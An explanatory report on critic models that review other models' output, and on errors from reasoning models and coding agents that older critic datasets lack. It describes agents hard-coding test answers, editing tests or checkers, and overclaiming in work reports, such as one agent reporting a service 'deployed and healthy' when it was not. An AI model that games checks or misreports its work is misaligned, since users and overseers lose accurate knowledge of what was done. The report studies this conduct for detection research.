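# Errors of reasoning models and agents that older critic datasets do not contain

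## Critics, planted errors and the training of reasoning models and agents

A critic is a language model that reads the output of another model, called the generator, and describes the mistakes in it. Some critics are trained specifically for this, and others are general models instructed to look for faults. Both write in ordinary language, and a typical critique quotes a line of code or a sentence and explains what is wrong with it.

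Researchers built critics because the people who judge model outputs miss mistakes, and those judgements steer training. Companies tuned chat models such as ChatGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type. Contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. If raters miss a bug in a polished answer and prefer it to a plain answer that works, the reward model learns that preference, and training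 makes the language model more likely to produce polished answers with bugs.

Checking an objection is usually easier than finding a fault unaided, so a second model that raises objections might help. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tried this on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. In one example, the answer to a question about a story's setting was a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is inside a video game. Labellers who could read the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone.

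The best-known critic is CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's answers, mainly in Python code. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the example of a function that should open files only inside a folder named /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name would pass this check. For example, "/safedir_old" also starts with "/safedir".

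McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a substantially lower rating. Some of this gap comes from selection, since the critic had picked out the answers behind the 24%, but finding suspect answers is much of what a critic is for.

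Critics also report bugs that do not exist. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims are more likely to catch a real bug, but also more likely to contain a false alarm or a trivial complaint.

### Why people plant errors

CriticGPT was also trained with RLHF. It wrote several critiques of each answer, contractors rated them, and a reward model learned to predict the ratings. The original difficulty recurs when contractors rate critiques. A contractor who has not found the bug cannot easily tell whether a critique that reports one is right, or whether a critique that reports none has missed something.

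A planted error, which is a mistake that someone deliberately puts into an output, avoids this problem because its place and nature are known from the start. (A natural error is one that a model made without being asked to, like the /safedir check above.) Suppose a contractor edits a loop so that it runs one step too far. If one critique complains about the variable names and another says that the loop overruns its list, the contractor knows at once that the second is better, without working through the rest of the program. For CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, recorded what they had done, and then compared critiques of the altered code.

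McAleese and colleagues give further reasons for planting bugs. Many unedited answers contain no serious mistake, and a critic learns little about finding bugs from critiques of sound answers. Raters also respond to a critique's style, which matters less when they have a definite bug to look for. The results support planting. Contractors agreed with each other less often about critiques of unedited code, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. However, GPT-4 did the grading for this last comparison, and the paper gives no human grades for those critics.

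A dataset of planted errors contains only the kinds of mistake that people thought to plant, in the kind of output they were working with. In the first half of 2024, that output was a chat model's answer to a single question.

### From human ratings to automatic checks

The best-known critic dataset, the one behind CriticGPT, is slightly older than the generators that now matter most. OpenAI announced CriticGPT on June 27, 2024, and added o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, to ChatGPT on September 12. A reasoning model writes out a long stretch of working before it answers, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits reinforcement learning with improving that working. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and OpenAI released Codex, an agent for software work, in May 2025.

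These newer models still learn from human ratings, but in a large part of their training the reward comes from a program that checks the output. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. The field calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces to the 2024 papers on DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3.

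*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the procedure in detail. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the checker gives each a reward *r*, which for simplicity can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (DeepSeek added a second reward for keeping to the required format.) The training algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

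Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Rarer successes get larger advantages, so the algorithm more strongly reinforces whatever produced them. If only one attempt at a hard problem passes, it gets an advantage of about +3.9.

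The formula does not account for how the attempt succeeded. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately rewarded correct final answers and left the reasoning unconstrained, because they thought human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Another reason DeepSeek used a program as the judge was that its researchers had found learned reward models prone to reward hacking in large training runs. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what a software tool would return, learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. The judge's scores rose, but the predictions became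 no more accurate.

Confident prose does not affect the result of an automatic check such as a test suite. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a textbook, accordingly calls such rewards hard to game, provided that the program checks what the developer wants. Tests may not meet that condition, because they try a program on only some inputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes solutions that pass the check without being correct as the "only failure mode" of the method, but there is another. A check that compares final answers also gives full reward to a right answer whose reasoning is bad or unrelated to the answer. OpenAI's announcement of o1 already mentioned instances of reward hacking in the company's safety tests.

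DeepSeek-R1 was trained with both automatic checks and reward models based on preferences. Its last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and added the preference rewards only for the final 400, to cover helpfulness and other qualities that no program can check. The researchers kept this part short because more of it could lead to reward hacking. Reward hacking can therefore arise with either kind of training, but the shortcuts that earn reward differ. A human rater reads the answer and may like a bad one, whereas a test suite isn't swayed by how appealing the code is but also doesn't examine why a function is written the way it is.

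### Traces, trajectories and work reports

The newer generators also produce kinds of text that chat models of early 2024 seldom produced, and several of the errors occur only there.

A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. DeepSeek's training template puts the trace and the answer in separate pairs of tags. In one published trace, the model has to solve an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides, expands the result into a fourth-degree equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and starts again from the original equation. Traces like this run to hundreds or thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). For o1, OpenAI chose to hide the raw traces and show users a model-written summary.

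*Agentic Much?* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools and pursues a given goal. Codex, for instance, can read and edit a software project's files and run commands. Its tasks usually take between one and thirty minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, in part so that it would keep running the tests until they passed.

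The ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run is its trajectory. *A^2Agent* (2026) writes it as

τ = (*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*_T, *ŷ*)

where *q* is the request, each *a* is an action such as a command, each *o* is what came back, and *ŷ* is the final output. Take a request to repair a program that misreads dates. The trajectory might hold a search for the word "date", the list of files that the search returned, an edit to one of them, a test run with two failures, a second edit, a clean test run and a closing message.

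That closing message is the work report, in which an agent tells the user what it did and found. Few users read the trajectory, so the work report is usually all they know about the job. Yang and colleagues open with a real example. A user's program had failed because tables were missing from its database. The agent did edit the code, but it wrongly reported that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and met the same errors. When the user complained, the agent looked again and found that its new routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment.

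CriticGPT could not have checked that sentence from its usual input, which was a question and an answer. Newer critics read more. The critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), for example, reviews a coding agent's run and looks for twelve categories of trajectory-level error.

### The four kinds of error

Reasoning models and agents make four kinds of error that older critic datasets do not contain. In special-casing, a generator writes code that passes the known tests without solving the general problem. In overclaiming, an agent reports an action or a degree of completion that its own trajectory contradicts. An unfaithful trace is a reasoning trace that omits or misstates what determined the answer. The fourth kind is an error spread over many steps. The decisive error, which is the earliest mistake that made the run fail, can occur long before anything looks wrong.

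These errors overlap in practice, since an agent that has special-cased a function may well report that the function works, but they differ in what a critic has to compare. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) make one such distinction in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. A reader spots a hallucination by comparing a statement with the source text or with facts about the world, and an overclaim by comparing the statement with the agent's own record of tool calls.

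The datasets that people used to train critics don't contain these errors, but earlier models did make some of them. The evidence that Smyth and colleagues cite for unfaithful explanations begins with a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. That was a year before CriticGPT, when models wrote out their reasoning only when prompted to. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues were already worried that a model might learn to give solutions that look good to a careless evaluator but are wrong in ways the evaluator tends to miss.

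## What the older planted-bug datasets kept and discarded

### Critiques of summaries, 2022

The direct predecessor of the CriticGPT data was a set of critiques that Saunders and colleagues collected in 2022, mostly of natural mistakes. Labellers read a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web page, wrote questions about particular aspects of it, and gave sample answers in the form of summaries of up to a paragraph. OpenAI trained a model on these samples. Labellers then critiqued the model's own summaries, describing one flaw per critique and rating its severity from minor to critical. For some critiques, they also chose a category: "coverage" for missing information, "accuracy" for wrong information, "coherence" for confusing writing, or "other". The training set had about 15,000 critiques of these summaries and another 19,000 from question-answering and general summary tasks.

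The critic learned only by imitating the labellers, without reinforcement learning. Saunders and colleagues point out that such a model is unlikely to raise an objection that no labeller would have written.

The planted errors served mainly as a test. Labellers shown eight model-written critiques might accept bad ones along with good ones, which is hard to detect on an ordinary summary. Some labellers therefore wrote misleading answers, each with a severe flaw that would take a reader a long time to find, and wrote a critique describing that flaw. Other labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them.

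The critic's input was the passage, the question and the answer. This is enough evidence to identify the errors in question, since an accuracy flaw contradicts the passage and a coverage flaw leaves out part of it. Another weakness of the task was that people needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, which left little for a critic to add. There was also no objective standard for a good summary or critique, and labellers agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful. Saunders and colleagues suggested moving to harder tasks with more objective answers, such as programming.

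### From a ChatGPT answer to a training example

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, moved to programming. Almost all of its questions and answers came from data OpenAI was already collecting to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues kept an answer if at least half of its lines were Python, then cut it down to its largest block of code. If ChatGPT had replied with a function, a paragraph on how it works, a short usage example and a warning about a case it had not handled, the critic would get only the question and the function.

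These code blocks were short. The ones that contractors altered averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% of them had 660 or fewer.

The contractor who planted a bug in the code described it as if they had come across it while reviewing someone's work. They were also supposed to check that a language-model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for the research team to find as well. The researchers updated the critic twice during the project, so much of the data was hard for ChatGPT and much was hard for an early version of CriticGPT.

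The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own explanation of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a trivial complaint or an invented problem, how concise it was, and how good it was relative to the others. Contractors tended to overrate their own explanations, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful.

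The reward model learned from the overall rankings, and the critic then trained against it. McAleese and colleagues added a search on top of the trained critic. The search program makes the critic start by quoting a piece of the answer and commenting on it, keeps the most promising continuations, and makes the critic quote another piece. From 28 candidates it selects the critique with the highest value of

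*R* + *k* × *n*

where *R* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of quoted pieces, and *k* is a weight that the researchers choose. A larger *k* gives longer critiques, with more real bugs and more false alarms. At the standard setting a critique quoted about four pieces of code.

The paper's appendix gives total and average lengths for the training data, and dividing one by the other yields about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones. That makes the altered share 56%, which is lower than one would expect from the paper's main text, where McAleese and colleagues attribute the "large majority" of the training data to planting. OpenAI did not release the dataset, so outsiders cannot settle this, and they also cannot count which kinds of bug the contractors planted. (Saunders and colleagues did release theirs.)

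### Planted bugs and the bugs that raters had caught

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on code with planted bugs that they had kept out of training, and on code with natural bugs from ChatGPT's training data. The natural bugs came from answers that a rater had marked down, pointing out a clear fault.

The planted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones, and people found them harder to catch. Part of this difference arises because contractors had tried to get the planted bugs past a critic, whereas somebody had already caught every bug in the natural set. We can therefore learn little from the natural set about the natural bugs that nobody noticed, which are the ones people most need a critic to catch.

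If an edit left an obvious mark, a critic could learn to spot tampering without understanding the code. In a test for such marks, small models trained to tell altered code from unaltered code did poorly and larger ones did better, which suggests that the edits left no obvious mark.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each answer. By a rough extrapolation, a model without the critic training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT.

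An appendix to the paper reports that, without the search step, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was greater on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues observe that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. A likely reason is that complaints about anything other than the planted bug seldom raised a critique's rating, and could lower it if the contractor thought the problem was trivial or invented. If so, training on data that lacks a type of error may make the critic less likely to mention it than the model it started from. The search step improved results on both planted and natural bugs, so the omission was at least partly reversible.

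McAleese and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their work. Their snippets were short, came from a single file, and required no navigation of a larger project, and they wrote that this setting resembled the ChatGPT of 2024 more than the agents they expected later. They did not investigate bugs spread over many lines. OpenAI described the work in its announcement as covering errors that a reviewer can point out in one place. The researchers also acknowledged that contractors' bugs differ from the mistakes models naturally make, and proposed having models plant the bugs in future.

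### What a critic would have to read

Some errors cannot be confirmed from a question and a block of code alone, however capable the critic is. This report calls an error decidable if a careful reader could confirm it from the critic's input alone. The table applies this test to the four newer kinds of error. It is based on their definitions and CriticGPT's input format, not on an experiment.

| Error | What the critic must read | What a question and a code block lack |
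| --- | --- | --- |
| Special-casing | The task, the code, and the tests the generator could see; in doubtful cases, results on held-out tests | The tests and the results |
| Overclaiming | The work report and the trajectory; sometimes also the state of the environment, such as the files or servers the agent worked on | The report, the trajectory and the environment |
| Unfaithful trace | The question, the trace and the answer, with evidence of what determined the answer | The trace and the evidence |
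| Error spread over many steps | The whole trajectory and its outcome; to confirm the decisive error, a rerun with that step corrected | Everything except the request and part of the final product |

Special-casing comes closest to fitting the old format. If a function should sort any list but contains fixed outputs for three particular lists, a critic can tell from the code alone that it is wrong. In subtler cases, the critic also needs the tests. For example, an agent might repair a program that misreads dates by adding a branch that turns "29/02/2019", a date that does not exist, into 1 March. The branch could be a sensible rule written too narrowly, or the agent could have copied the date from a failing test. A critic with only the question and the code can object that one impossible date gets special treatment. If it also finds that exact date in the tests, it has good reason to call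 the branch special-casing. Held-out tests with other impossible dates would then show whether the repair is general.

Detecting overclaiming requires comparing a model's report of its work with its trajectory, and the old format includes neither. Even if a ChatGPT answer had ended with a claim to have run the code on the user's file, OpenAI's extraction step would have removed the claim before the critic saw it.

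A critic doesn't always need to read the trajectory. Smyth and colleagues gave agents sets of files to review and used a program to work out, from the tool calls and their results, which files' contents had reached the agent. The language model that judged the final replies received that list but not the trajectory. The list has to be complete, however, and some agents delegate part of their reading to other agents, whose actions the software may store separately. Smyth and colleagues collected these records before they counted anything, because otherwise an agent could look dishonest for reporting a file that its helper had read.

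Other claims are harder to check. Yang and colleagues examined 395 claims that coding agents had later admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. They could not classify 56 of them, even with the conversations and tool records, because the records did not establish the state of the work at the time. To settle such a claim, a critic would have to inspect the environment. A hasty reader can also misread the records. In one case, an agent sent off a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result in its records was for an older version, and later checks found the old process still running.

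A trace can be orderly and even correct without mentioning what actually produced the answer. Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice physics question and adds that they think the answer is B. The model writes a page of mechanics and answers B. The page looks the same whether the mechanics or the user's remark produced the answer. One way to find out is to ask the question repeatedly with and without the remark and see whether the answers change. A critic therefore needs the results of such a test or other evidence from outside the trace. Some cases are easier, such as a trace whose working leads to one number while the final answer gives another, but a critic that reads only the final code can't check those either.

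When an error is spread over many steps, the final product may contain nothing a critic could fault. Suppose the agent with the dates starts by searching the project for "date" and misses a second file, which uses "timestamp". All its later edits are correct, but the program still fails. A critic that sees only the edited function will correctly report no error in it. A critic that reads the whole run can flag the search as a possible cause, but to confirm this, someone would have to correct the search and rerun the agent from that point. CriticGPT's output format would also have been an obstacle, because each comment attaches to a quoted piece of the answer and the mistake is not in the answer.

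The 2022 format suits these errors better than its successor in one respect. Saunders and colleagues gave the critic a source text along with the question and answer, and an agent's trajectory could replace that text. An overclaim would then resemble an accuracy flaw, and a report that omits a failed test would resemble a coverage flaw. But the passages in their training data were mostly shorter than 2,048 tokens, so critics had no practice with anything close to the length of an agent's run.

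### Why the errors are missing

An error can be missing from a critic dataset because the critic's input leaves out the evidence, because the generator seldom made the error, or because nobody asked the annotators to plant it or look for it. Each cause needs a different remedy. A longer input does not help if the generator never made the error, nor does a better generator if the annotators were told to look for something else.

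For overclaiming and errors spread over many steps, the input and the generator were both at fault. CriticGPT's examples were single answers, and a model that writes one function in reply to one question has few actions to misreport and few steps over which to spread a mistake. If OpenAI had added a field for the trajectory in early 2024, there would have been little to put in it. (Some datasets of that period did label each step of a mathematical solution, but those were solutions on a page and not records of actions.)

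Models of the time did produce unfaithful reasoning, as the 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues had shown. ChatGPT's coding answers often came with explanations, some of which may well have misstated how the model arrived at the code, but OpenAI discarded that text. Keeping it would have helped only partly, since a contractor cannot tell from a single explanation what really determined the answer.

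The input format explains less about special-casing than about the other errors, because crude examples would still appear in the extracted code block. The use of ChatGPT as the generator probably explains more, since its answers went to human raters and it had no tests to fit when a question came without them. But McAleese and colleagues do not report how often ChatGPT special-cased anything, and a few instances could be among the unaltered answers in their training set.

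The contractors' instructions also made them less likely to plant special-casing. A contractor could easily have done so by replacing a general function with one that handles only the examples in the user's question. But the task was to insert a subtle bug and explain it as in code review, and someone with that task will more naturally change a boundary condition or drop a check. The rule that a critic should miss the bug in one of three attempts would also have discouraged the more blatant kinds of special-casing. For unaltered answers, contractors were asked on the rating form about any clear and severe problem, so they could credit a critique that noticed a hard-coded result, but they had to think of that category themselves. By comparison, the critic's prompt in *Steer, Don't Solve* lists its categories under specification, reasoning and coordination, and requires the critic to report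 on each of them and cite evidence.

### How far CriticGPT's skill carried over

Arguably, none of this matters much. CriticGPT was trained on Python, but most of the "flawless" ChatGPT answers on which McAleese and colleagues tested it were not coding tasks. Some of its advantage over a plain second rating (24% against 6%) came from selection, but it still found real mistakes in kinds of answers it had not been trained on. Training mostly on planted bugs also improved its performance on natural ones, where it caught more bugs and raised fewer false alarms than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. If skill carries over from Python to general questions and from planted bugs to natural ones, perhaps it also carries over to detecting special-casing or overclaiming.

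A critic trained on planted bugs might catch special-casing that is visible in the code, but the published results don't settle whether it would. For the other errors, the result on "flawless" answers is weak evidence. Those answers covered different subjects from the training data, but the critic still read a question and an answer, and a contractor could confirm its objection from the same material. However well a critic judges answers, it cannot tell whether a command ran if its input does not include the command.

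Critics trained without planted bugs did poorly, which is a good argument for planting bugs in code. But both training sets and both test sets consisted of questions and code blocks, so this comparison also provides no evidence about errors that the format could not represent.

One experiment came closer to the conditions under which reasoning models learn. McAleese and colleagues took hard competition problems, sampled many ChatGPT solutions to each, and used a test suite to find one that passed and one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code. Critiques from an early CriticGPT-like model did not help them significantly. The researchers suspected this was because it took many attempts to produce a passing solution, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique. The critic's job was still to find the program that failed the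 tests, so code special-cased to pass them would not have counted as wrong.

OpenAI later moved away from this format. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and not suitable for deployment. Maja Trębacz had worked on both projects. The newer reviewer examines proposed changes to real software. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. The team provided both abilities together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Training the reviewer specifically for code review improved it further.

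A reviewer with the repository can usually read the tests and try the code on new inputs, so it has most of what it needs to catch special-casing. The repository generally does not contain the agent's trajectory. If the agent says it tried the program on the user's data before submitting the change, Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer can run the program itself but cannot tell from the code whether the agent did.

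## Code fitted to the tests instead of the task

Automatic rewards encourage special-casing more directly than any other error, because code that handles only the tested inputs receives the same reward as code that handles every input.

### Why special-casing pays

Suppose an honest attempt at a problem passes with probability *p*. A special-cased attempt always passes the visible tests, but a further check, such as held-out tests or a critic, catches it with probability *q*, and it then earns nothing. If a pass earns 1, the honest attempt earns *p* on average and the special-cased attempt earns 1 − *q*. Special-casing pays as long as

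1 − *q* > *p*

With *p* = 0.4, special-casing the tests has a higher expected reward than honest work until *q* reaches 0.6. On a problem that honest attempts solve only once in twenty tries, it has the higher expected reward until the check catches 95% of special-cased code, so the check has to be most reliable on the hardest problems. False alarms raise the required *q*. If the check also rejects a tenth of the honest solutions, the probability that an honest attempt passes falls from 0.4 to 0.36, and *q* has to reach 0.64.

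An agent that can run the tests itself may score higher still by trying honestly first and special-casing only if the tests keep failing. If the honest attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a check catches special-casing with probability *q*, the expected score is *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This is more than *p* for any *q* below 1, because the failed attempt would have scored nothing. To remove this advantage, developers have to penalize detected special-casing. With a penalty of one full point, the fallback no longer raises the expected score once the check catches half the cases.

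Procedures like DeepSeek's strongly reinforce a rare pass however it came about, so training makes special-casing more common if it occasionally appears and gets past the check, even if the generator never calculates any of this.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, deliberately produced the effect by training an open-weight coding model on contest problems, with rewards from an incomplete test program that had three known weaknesses. They also scored the solutions with a complete test program that was not used in training. The pass rate on the weak tests climbed to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. The weak tests were therefore a useful reward for the first hundred steps, and frequent hacking began only around step 164. The hacks interfered with the test program instead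 of hard-coding answers, so the experiment is better evidence about the incentive to exploit weak tests than about special-casing itself.

Better tests suppressed the hacking only while they were in use. When Beigi and colleagues switched an already hacking model to the complete tests, the share of hacks fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. After 80 steps, they brought back the weak tests, and hacking was frequent again 22 steps later. In other runs, they fixed two of the three weaknesses, and the model switched to exploiting the third.

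### A planted bug and a lookup

For example, the task might be to write a function that counts the prime numbers up to *n*, in a project that already has a working `is_prime`. The visible tests check that the function returns 4, 8 and 10 for inputs of 10, 20 and 30.

```python
# Solved properly
def count_primes(n):
    return sum(is_prime(k) for k in range(2, n + 1))

# With a planted off-by-one bug
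def count_primes(n):
    return sum(is_prime(k) for k in range(2, n))

# With a lookup of the test inputs
def count_primes(n):
    return {10: 4, 20: 8, 30: 10}.get(n, 0)
```

The buggy version stops one number too early. It still passes all three tests because 10, 20 and 30 are not prime. For 7, it returns 3 instead of 4. The lookup also passes the tests, but it returns 0 for 7.

A critic trained on planted bugs has practiced on code like the buggy version. The function's name and loop make its purpose clear, one boundary conflicts with that purpose, and changing `n` to `n + 1` fixes the bug. The lookup returns exactly the values its author put in, as intended, so a critic that searches for places where code departs from its evident purpose will find none. The fault is that this purpose differs from the task, and fixing it requires rewriting the whole function.

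A lookup this short is easy to spot, but shortcuts are harder to notice when the code also does real work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes solutions that compute the answer properly for small inputs but return a fixed value such as 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually the correct answer for large inputs.

Models often describe their own shortcuts accurately, which supports the idea that such code does what the model intended. At step 40 of the training run by Beigi and colleagues, the model's reasoning treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, the reasoning stated in 74% of cases that the output failed the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes similar behaviour in commercial models that disavowed cheating strategies when asked about them but used them anyway.

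*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured this over many runs, giving seven agents prediction tasks in which a shortcut raises the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one. In one task, the agent predicts a number for each row of a table, where the rows are grouped by source. The same groups appear in the training data and the public test set, so looking up a group's earlier values scores better than any prediction made without the shortcut. All the groups in the hidden set are new, so the lookup doesn't help there.

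Two model judges both labelled 681 of the 1,258 runs as reward hacking. In 404 of these (59.3%), the agent named the shortcut or questioned its validity in its own writing. Prasad and colleagues also report a figure of 92.4%, which includes general remarks about overfitting. In most of the 404, the agent presented the shortcut as a successful method, and in 113 it questioned the method but submitted it anyway. Naming a shortcut is weaker evidence than objecting to it, since an agent may name a method without realising that the user would reject it.

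### The forms it takes

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 hacks of 331 tasks. In each task, an agent works at a command line and an automatic check decides whether it succeeded. The most common classes of hack are listed below, and a run can belong to several.

| Class | Runs | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | The code passes the tests but contains no real logic |
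| Hard-coded output | 1,071 | The agent supplies the expected results without computing them |
| Loophole in the requirements | 849 | The solution meets the wording of the task and violates its intent |
| Reading the expected answers | 529 | The agent reads the checker's code or its answer key |
| Replaced tools | 428 | The agent swaps or patches programs on the system |
| Oversimplified method | 339 | A trivially simple method happens to pass |
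| Tampering with shared state | 322 | The agent changes data that the task or its check depends on |

Hollow implementations, hard-coded outputs and oversimplified methods are forms of special-casing. A related way for an agent to earn the reward is to read the answers or tamper with the check. A critic may need the trajectory to notice this, because the final code can look ordinary.

Bercovich and colleagues prompted these agents to hack by adding to each task an instruction to look for ways to pass the check without solving the task as intended. They kept only the tasks where this worked. The counts therefore show which hacks agents can find when told to look for them, but don't measure how often agents hack without being told to.

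Agents take such shortcuts without being prompted to. METR's 2025 report mentions agents altering tests or scoring code and gaining access to the reference answer. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, describes a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which models did very well on coding tests by bypassing them. According to Gabor and colleagues, the model in that paper was an early version of one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models.

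### How often agents do it unprompted

It is often hard to prove that a passing solution is a hack. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench, and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. For example, if the description implies that f(2) is 4, a test might check for 5. They told the agents to follow the description and to stop if they found a faulty test, so any solution that passed had broken the instructions.

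GPT-5 passed 76% of the software repairs in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On contest problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. To pass the contradictory tests, Claude models mostly edited them, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. When one value was wrong, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for the tests.

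Most real tasks have an honest solution, and the rates can be much lower on those tasks. For EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 difficult contest problems, nine of which turned out to have unfair tests. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, most of the test cases and the script that runs them, all of which it could edit. On the 145 fair problems, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers once, Anthropic's Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI never, although Gemini once modified the test script. Claude Code also submitted 30 "heuristic" solutions, which use a structured shortcut that works for many inputs but doesn't solve the general problem. Gabor and colleagues consider these undesirable but do not call them reward hacking.

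They compare their rates with developers' figures. In the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the older Sonnet 4 failed held-out tests on 5% of a set of tasks prone to hacking and triggered Anthropic's detector on 14%. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1% on both measures. Anthropic did not release the tasks or evidence of the detector's accuracy, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between 5% and 14% comes from false alarms. In METR's tests of GPT-5, 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) involved reward hacking.

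The agents in BaitBench hacked far more often. On average, the two judges called 57.1% of runs reward hacking, ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are high partly because the judges were told to count a solution as a hack even if ordinary optimisation led the agent to the shortcut.

The differences between benchmarks roughly match how much a model gains by cheating. Codex solved 77% of the fair EvilGenie problems honestly, so it had little to gain from hard-coding. In ImpossibleBench an honest solution never passes, and in BaitBench's two regression tasks no honest prediction can match the shortcut's score. GPT-5's 2.9% rate on impossible contest problems doesn't fit this pattern, so the incentive can't be the only factor.

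Britain's AI Security Institute measured how often newer models cheated in security exercises that require an agent to find a hidden piece of text. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* explains that the institute counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut, so these figures cover more than fitting code to tests. Most of the models did not admit the cheating when asked.

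Hacking at such rates can make it hard to say how capable a model is. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating it detected:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
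| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Excluding the affected runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

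### What catches it

Held-out tests are the traditional safeguard against this. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues hid 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and ran them after the agent had finished. Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers found that seven were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual input. Failing a held-out test shows that a solution is wrong but not why. For example, a hidden test on 7 would reject both the buggy version of the prime-counting function and the lookup.

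Held-out tests also miss some shortcuts. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all the hidden tests because the test cases for that problem were too similar. In two of the three cases where Claude Code hard-coded answers to a fair problem, it covered so few inputs that the code failed even the visible tests. Anyone who examines only passing solutions will miss such attempts.

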